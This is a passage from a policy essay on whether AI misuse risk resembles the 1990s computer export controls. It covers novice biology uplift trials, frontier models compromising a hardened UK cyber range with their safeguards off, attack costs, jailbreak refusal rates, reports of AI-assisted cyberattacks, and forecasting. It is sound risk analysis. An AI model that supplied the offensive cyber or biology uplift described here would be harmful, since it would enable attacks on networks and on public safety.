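METR (2026), an AI evaluation group with a researcher on the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation for the gap between that result and the trial's is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which is consistent with this explanation.

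A later analysis found a second cause, which matters more for the future. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with a choice that a participant can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the bench work looked like the obstacle.

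The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Others had chosen the wrong method. The models had often given wrong advice about these choices. Only 29 people had started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, which is 41 per cent of that group and 21 per cent of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better.

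Some of the people with a bad plan would no doubt also have failed at the bench, so 41 per cent is an upper estimate. Still, a lack of tacit knowledge may be a lasting obstacle, whereas better models can fix bad advice. The trial fairly measures what AI did for novices in the summer of 2025, but it probably underestimates what AI could do for them now.

### What a laboratory task leaves out

Even a clear positive result would not have shown that participants could carry out an attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. Nobody handled a dangerous pathogen. The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain one, produce enough of it and release it, all without attracting attention, as a real attacker would have to.

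The trial also made the work harder than it would be for an attacker. Participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, and a real group might recruit a trained biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that uplift differs so much between kinds of attacker that researchers should report it separately for each. A lone attacker mostly gains information and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment. A state gains less in proportion but can do more with a small improvement.

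Tests done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices. Ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, while the other 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience and did longer computer tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The earlier evidence in that comparison was limited. A 2024 trial of attack planning had 15 teams and found no significant uplift, and two laboratory pilots in 2025 had eight and ten participants.

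AI companies now run such trials before releasing a model, though some are too small to be very useful. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise that compared Beam with Kimi K3, a model already on the market. This comparison is a sensible way to assess what another release would add. But the trial had few participants, one extreme result and no statistically significant finding, so it cannot support the company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

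### An AI against a hardened network

A cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers, so a test can measure whether an AI model's attack works rather than whether its advice is good. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulated a small, weakly defended company network.

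AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder cyber range. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and unlike in earlier ranges, its builders did not plant a way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

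The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no one was monitoring the network to expel intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. There were also so few runs that the success rates are uncertain. Even a perfect record over 12 runs is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. These limitations don't change the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol.

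The results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI has given both models for cyber capability. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. However, the results come from one simulated network, which is a small sample of such systems. In a separate test on real software, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), more than double the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

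### What $168 buys

Constantin reports that successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The quickest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These are charges for using a model on somebody else's computers. OpenAI paid for the training once, and each user pays only for the answers. An attacker with only a laptop could afford $168, about a tenth of the launch price of the RTX 4090 gaming card that American rules kept out of China. Ten thousand dollars would pay for about 60 attempts. A limit on the speed of exported chips, however strict, could stop such a buyer only by preventing someone from training the model in the first place.

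The price of computing is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, and access to the model matters far more. AISI had the safeguards switched off, whereas ordinary customers use the model with them on. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but a 15-hour attack needs many answers from the model, and the company may notice and close the account.

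Developers cannot control who uses a model once its weights are published. In tests during 2025, AISI found that openly available models trailed the best ones in cyber capability by six to ten months, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. If a lag of that length held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the second half of 2027. AISI cautions that its figures do not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability. If they do, the safeguards will have given defenders less than a year of extra time.

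### Attacks since September 2026

The attacks people have actually carried out look much less advanced than Zero Energy. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This let them work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. They exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get.

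*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the agency's finding that some attacks disabled services and others gave intruders access they could use later. One of the tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

Evidence from Japan is more striking but less certain. According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had therefore risen at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how the intruders got in. On 5 December, Newsweek reported a new FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure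 around the world since at least October.

| Report | Harm | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| British organisations, since September | Some downtime, some footholds in networks | Identified by the NCSC |
| European Commission, October | A compromise of its systems | Reported |
| Japan, October | 830 breach reports in 16 days | Suspected in many cases |
| Critical infrastructure worldwide, since October | Targeting, which may or may not have led to damage | Stated by the FBI |

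These reports show that AI has made ordinary cybercrime easier, which gives governments good reason to act even if nothing worse follows. None of them describes a catastrophe as New York's law defines it.

The counts may also be too low or too high. Investigators can easily spot these AI tools because the tools try one weakness after another in quick succession, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. An attacker who used AI only to write a convincing email, or to find one flaw before attacking by hand, might never appear in the figures. But officials who have just heard about AI attacks may mistake ordinary automation for AI.

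On 3 November, NCSC chief Richard Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the large number of newly discovered flaws. The report of a marked rise came three weeks later. The experts' observation and that report are consistent if attackers were mostly using AI against old, unfixed weaknesses and had barely started on the new ones.

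### Harm from decontrolled computers

Nobody ran trials like these on the computers of the 1990s, so evidence of any harm they did has to come from the histories of particular weapons. Proving harm would require showing that an exported or clustered computer ran a particular calculation, that the calculation led to a design choice, and that the weapon would have been worse or finished later without that choice. For the best-documented purchases, such as those for the Russian weapons laboratories, there is public evidence of the sale but no public account of what the computers calculated.

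Outsiders would struggle to detect AI misuse. American inspectors in China could not check what a computer was doing, and a cluster built from shop-bought parts left no export record.

The weapons also provide little evidence of whether computers helped, because none of the three countries, China, India and Pakistan, is known to have tested a nuclear device since the 1990s. Foreign intelligence agencies might eventually notice a lighter or more reliable warhead, but they could not easily trace it to a computer simulation, because stolen designs, old test data or better engineering could have had the same effect.

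Even if there were no proven cases, that would therefore be weak evidence that the decontrolled computers did no harm. It would be better evidence against the most dramatic fears, such as a minor state suddenly producing advanced weapons because it could buy servers, since other countries would probably have seen the missiles and tests.

AI misuse should be easier to observe in some respects. Victims of cyberattacks usually learn of them eventually, and a company that rents out its model keeps records of what people asked. A biological attack that killed many people would be impossible to miss, though investigators might not discover that the attacker had used AI, particularly if the model ran on a private computer. But mass attacks are rare, so a few years without one would not prove that the models are safe. The trials are therefore important, because they can measure an effect before anyone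 is harmed.

### Whether defences can keep up

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore do not want society to depend on withholding the models or on training them to behave. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also argue that the most neglected defence is resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that change would be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

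Much of the evidence supports them. In the biology trial, few novices completed the work, even with access to the best models of the day. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Defenders also have the same tools. Horne said that the developers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

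But slow organisational change is also a problem for defenders. A security fix protects a hospital only after somebody there installs it, which may require testing it on old equipment and switching systems off on a quiet night. A criminal can try a new tool the same afternoon without anyone's permission. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its misuse. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

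Kapoor and colleagues would accept much of this. They say that institutions need serious reform and that governments still have to build resilience. The General Accounting Office had no success with similar advice about computers in 2000. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who would rather slow AI down mostly about whether organisations will adopt defences in time. The record is not encouraging, because organisations have ignored basic security advice for years.

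Zero Energy also weakens the NCSC's assurance that good practice is enough. That assurance concerned attackers using cheap open models, who mostly got in through neglected weaknesses. Zero Energy had been built with many of the recommended practices, and the NCSC had reviewed its design, yet the two strongest models got through every time they completed a run. Afterwards, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The recommended practices stop nearly every attack today, but they may stop far fewer if open models match those two models in 2027.

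However, the range had no defenders. A real company can detect an intruder on its network and disconnect the affected machines, and an AI that tries many things quickly is more likely to set off alarms. Neither side can say how much of the models' advantage would remain until somebody repeats the test with a competent security team on duty.

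## What past cases can show about a future risk

Tests of AI cover only the models that exist at the time, so anyone assessing later models has to extrapolate. Many people do so from the history of computer controls. Historians and political scientists have studied how officials reason from precedent, mostly in decisions about war, and have produced a usable method for it along with many examples of people doing it badly.

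### Likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course for mid-career officials. Their students knew little history but constantly cited it to support decisions they already thought right. Neustadt and May's book *Thinking in Time* (1986) offers a remedy, which Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) condenses into five questions: what is known about the situation, what is unclear, what is presumed, how it resembles past events, and how it differs from them.

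A review in The New York Review of Books recounts one of the book's examples, President Truman's decision to fight in Korea in 1950. Truman thought the communists were acting as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had in the 1930s, and none of his advisers questioned the comparison. Neustadt and May support the decision to repel the invasion. The mistake of the 1930s was failing to stop aggressors, so the comparison justified restoring the border between the two Koreas, but not Truman's later order to advance into the North, which brought China into the war.

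An advocate can also rig the list of likenesses and differences by choosing which moments to compare. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, compared the American position in Vietnam with that of France in 1954 and found many differences and almost no likenesses. By 1954 France had half a million troops in an unpopular war. The review suggests that France in 1950 or 1951, before it had committed those troops, would have been a fairer comparison. The Power Mac story has a similar fault, because it compares AI now, when nobody knows the outcome, with the computers of 1999 as they look 25 years later.

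Ordinary computers became faster than the export limits, and American computers reached Russian weapons laboratories. It is unclear what the laboratories calculated with them. Many people who retell this history assume that a fear was baseless if nobody saw it come true, and that whatever made the computers harmless also applies to AI. The table lists the main similarities and differences between the two cases.

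| | Computers in the 1990s | AI compute now |
|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Theoretical speed | Chip performance, or operations used in training |
| What makes the limit outdated | Faster, cheaper hardware | Mainly better methods |
| What a would-be attacker still needs | Test data, materials, factories | Materials and laboratory skill for biology, much less for a cyberattack |
| Who can use the result | Whoever has the computer | Anyone with access to the trained model |
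| Whom officials want to stop | Mainly states | States and small groups |

Some of these rows matter more than others. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's view that a fruitful scientific analogy needs both corresponding properties and causal relations that connect the properties within each domain. Between sound and light, for example, loudness corresponds to brightness and pitch to colour. In the first two rows, the causes are similar: officials set a number, the technology improves, and the number no longer marks what they intended. The other three rows concern how computing power leads to harm, and their causes differ a great deal.

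### How officials choose a precedent

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued that historical comparisons shape leaders' decisions as well as justify them. Some scholars think leaders mostly use the comparisons to justify decisions they have already made. Using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, Khong concluded that three analogies (Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu) could account for the American choices in Vietnam in 1965.

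Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, summarises Khong's list of what an analogy helps an official do. It helps the official define the situation, assess the stakes and find a response, and then judge whether each option would work, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Someone who accepts the Power Mac as the precedent for AI therefore also accepts that officials have misunderstood a commercial product, that little is at stake, and that officials should leave the product alone, while someone who accepts enriched uranium as the precedent accepts the opposite conclusions.

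Khong believed that leaders often chose their analogies poorly. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein 2021) quotes his description of officials who choose "on the basis of superficial similarities". Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic. Another, the availability heuristic, is to use whatever comes to mind most easily. May had made the same complaint in the 1970s, adding that policymakers rarely test whether the first analogy they think of fits.

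The occupation of Iraq is a later example. David and Prémont, in *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*, describe how the Bush administration modelled it on the occupation of Germany after 1945. Noah Feldman, an adviser flying to Baghdad in spring 2003, noticed that his colleagues who were awake were all reading about post-war Germany and Japan, and none about Iraq. The occupiers removed members of Saddam Hussein's party from public life, as the Allies had done with Nazis, and dissolved the army. David and Prémont think that officials preferred Germany to more recent cases largely because it offered a plan that had worked. The comparison with uranium may appeal to supporters of chip controls for the same reason, since governments have guarded and inspected uranium for decades.

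*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) surveys 55 analogies for AI, including electricity, brains and weapons of mass destruction. Maas recommends asking what a comparison hides and what the alternatives are, rather than trying to find the correct one. Framing has only a limited effect, though. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people were more likely to favour law-and-order policies if they had read about crime as a "beast" rather than a "virus", but most in both groups favoured them.

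### Gaps in the record

Personal computers, business servers, clusters, games consoles and graphics accelerators all overtook the export rules or exposed their weaknesses because chips were getting faster and cheaper. Citing all five cases therefore mostly means counting one trend five times. That trend explains why the limits failed but not why no known catastrophe followed. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Mumford quotes, thought it a common mistake to neglect causes: "People pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened."

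People also remember an unrepresentative selection of cases. Apple's advertisement with the tanks is funny and easy to find. A computer that was never delivered makes a less memorable story, so far fewer people know that the Carter administration refused to let Moscow have a Cyber 76. Memorable disasters can mislead people in the other direction. In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu reminded President Ford of the 1918 epidemic, and the government prepared for an epidemic that never came.

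When a control prevents harm, there is usually nothing to see, but harm from a failed control can be hard to see too. The General Accounting Office's August 2002 audit, another report titled *Export Controls*, cites a 2001 government assessment which concluded that fast computers could reduce or even eliminate many of the visible signs of weapons programmes, including live tests. If so, a lack of visible weapons activity is weak evidence that the computers did not help. Inspections could not provide the missing evidence, since more than 700 checks on American computers in China were outstanding in January 2002.

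A government can also give up on a threshold while the danger remains. Defense Department officials told the auditors that they based the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, rather than on military uses. Computers at or below that speed met 98 per cent of the department's own computing needs. In 2001 the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories had concluded that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. That figure is not directly comparable with the limit, which measured theoretical performance, but the administration had no analysis showing that computers below the new limit were safe to sell.

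Wider access to computing brought harm, but seldom the kind officials designed export limits to prevent. Officials worried about warheads, missiles and submarines, while criminals used ordinary computers, far below any export threshold, for fraud, extortion and break-ins. Rules can also miss new weapons. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a system that could put them in space without technically placing them in orbit. AI laws that list particular catastrophes could have the same weakness, so a few years without a listed catastrophe would not rule out harms that nobody had thought to list.

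### What five cases imply about the next one

Suppose we count those five kinds of computing as five cases, none with a known catastrophe. The numbers in this calculation and the next are illustrations, not estimates of the danger from AI.

The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, turns a record like this into a probability. If an event has happened s times in n cases, then

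probability in the next case = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no catastrophes in five cases, the rule gives 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent. The extra 1 and 2 come from its starting assumption that every underlying rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With no cases at all, the rule gives 1 in 2, which is an odd starting estimate for a catastrophe. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, gives 1 in 12 for the same five cases.

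The choice of cases changes the answer much more.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Catastrophes | Probability for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode, as a single trend | 1 | 0 | 1 in 3 |
| Five kinds of computing | 5 | 0 | 1 in 7 |
| Each change to the American limits from 1993 to January 2002 | 7 | 0 | 1 in 9 |
| Five kinds of computing and the atomic bomb | 6 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| Each fast computer approved for countries such as China and Russia, November 1997 to August 1999 | 4,092 | 0 | 1 in 4,094 |

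The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet the highest answer is more than a thousand times the lowest. The last row is the least reasonable, because selling thousands of similar servers does not test thousands of separate dangers. But the rule does not specify how to count cases. It also assumes that AI is another case of the same kind, which is what people disagree about.

### Updating a 20 per cent belief

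Bayes' rule avoids that assumption. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI compute will lead to a catastrophe through misuse, and then learns about the false alarms over computers. The reader has to judge how likely this history would be in each case. Say the probability is 0.8 if the AI danger is real and 0.9 if it is not. Then

new belief = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.16 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.18

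The belief falls only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent because the two likelihoods are close together. Chips would have overtaken the limits of the 1990s whether or not AI became dangerous decades later, so the history would probably look much the same either way. It is still some evidence against the risk, because if officials tend to exaggerate the danger of new computing technology, the current alarm is a little more likely to be another mistake.

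To lower the belief from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the false alarms would have to be nearly five times as likely if AI were safe as if it were dangerous. It is hard to see why the history of desktop computers would depend so heavily on what AI can do now. Treating the five cases as independent and applying the same likelihoods to each would lower the belief only to 12 per cent, and would count the same trend five times.

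Direct evidence can have a much larger effect. A test result that was three times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not would raise the same 20 per cent belief to 43 per cent. A good test of a current model therefore deserves more weight than another case from the history of computing.

### Forecasts of computers and of AI

Officials and experts have also made forecasts about computing, some of which can be checked against what happened. In January 2002 the Bush administration raised the export limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. It justified this by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies it expected to make them.

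The auditors contacted all ten. By May, only Unisys was producing such a server. Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to build one, because there was little software or demand for it. Even Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had no server with more than 16 of the chips, according to IT World Canada.

The prediction had come from the industry that wanted the higher limit. Its representatives told Defense Department officials that the new servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would win the sales if the limit stayed the same. The Commerce Department did no formal study of foreign supply because, officials said, the industry had already made its case informally. Demand in the restricted countries was small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15.

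The State Department accepted that the justification had shortcomings but replied that clustering had made export controls ineffective anyway. The department may have been right, but the president's report had not made that argument, and an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single fast computer.

Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast of a 32 per cent score on the mathematics test FrontierMath was far too low, while one of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high.

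The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar errors in a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate progress in every new technology.

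*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, depicted very rapid progress towards superintelligence, and its forecast was too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent.

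| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US administration: makers of 32-processor Itanium servers, early 2002 | 10 companies | 1 by May 2002 |
| Todd: best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
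| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | September 2026 |

In both periods, people with products to sell expected those products to arrive sooner than they did, though AI company leaders were only a little early. The AI forecasts also suggest that a threshold based on expert expectations will become outdated sooner than the people who set it think. But faster progress has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted.

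Neither the auditors nor Todd scored forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Someone's accuracy about benchmark scores is therefore little reason to trust their estimate of the chance of disaster, whether it is high or low.

Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score. In the tournament, simply predicting no change did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who predicts no catastrophe every year has a perfect record until one happens. If the true risk were 2 per cent a year, that person would still have about an 82 per cent chance of being right for ten years in a row.

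### Blunt metrics and the danger behind them

The analogy is most useful as a warning about metrics. Maas cites the computer thresholds of the 1990s as an example of "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate something easy to define as a stand-in for what they care about, and the stand-in later stops tracking it. The thresholds were set as if computers would change far less than they did. A threshold based on a fixed number of training operations has the same weakness.

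The older rules also show how hard it can be to replace a bad metric. In 2002 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told the auditors that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law, and the discredited metric stayed in use until 2006. Countries can also end up with different limits. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, whose limits remained at 28,000. The European and American thresholds for AI training already differ by a factor of ten. Lawmakers can reduce these problems by letting regulators change both the threshold and the metric, and by setting a date for review.

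The history is much less useful as a reason to dismiss the danger. Pessimists Archive jokingly compares the gigaflop once treated as dangerous with today's far faster iPhone, which has not spread nuclear weapons. But a phone does not provide the test data, materials or factories that a weapons programme needs. An AI model can provide much more of what a cyberattack needs, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show, though a biological attack still takes materials and practical skill.

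Cheap computing made the old limits look foolish because millions of people had fast machines and no known catastrophe had followed. But if an AI model could help someone cause a catastrophe, cheaper computing and better training methods would give more people access to such a model.
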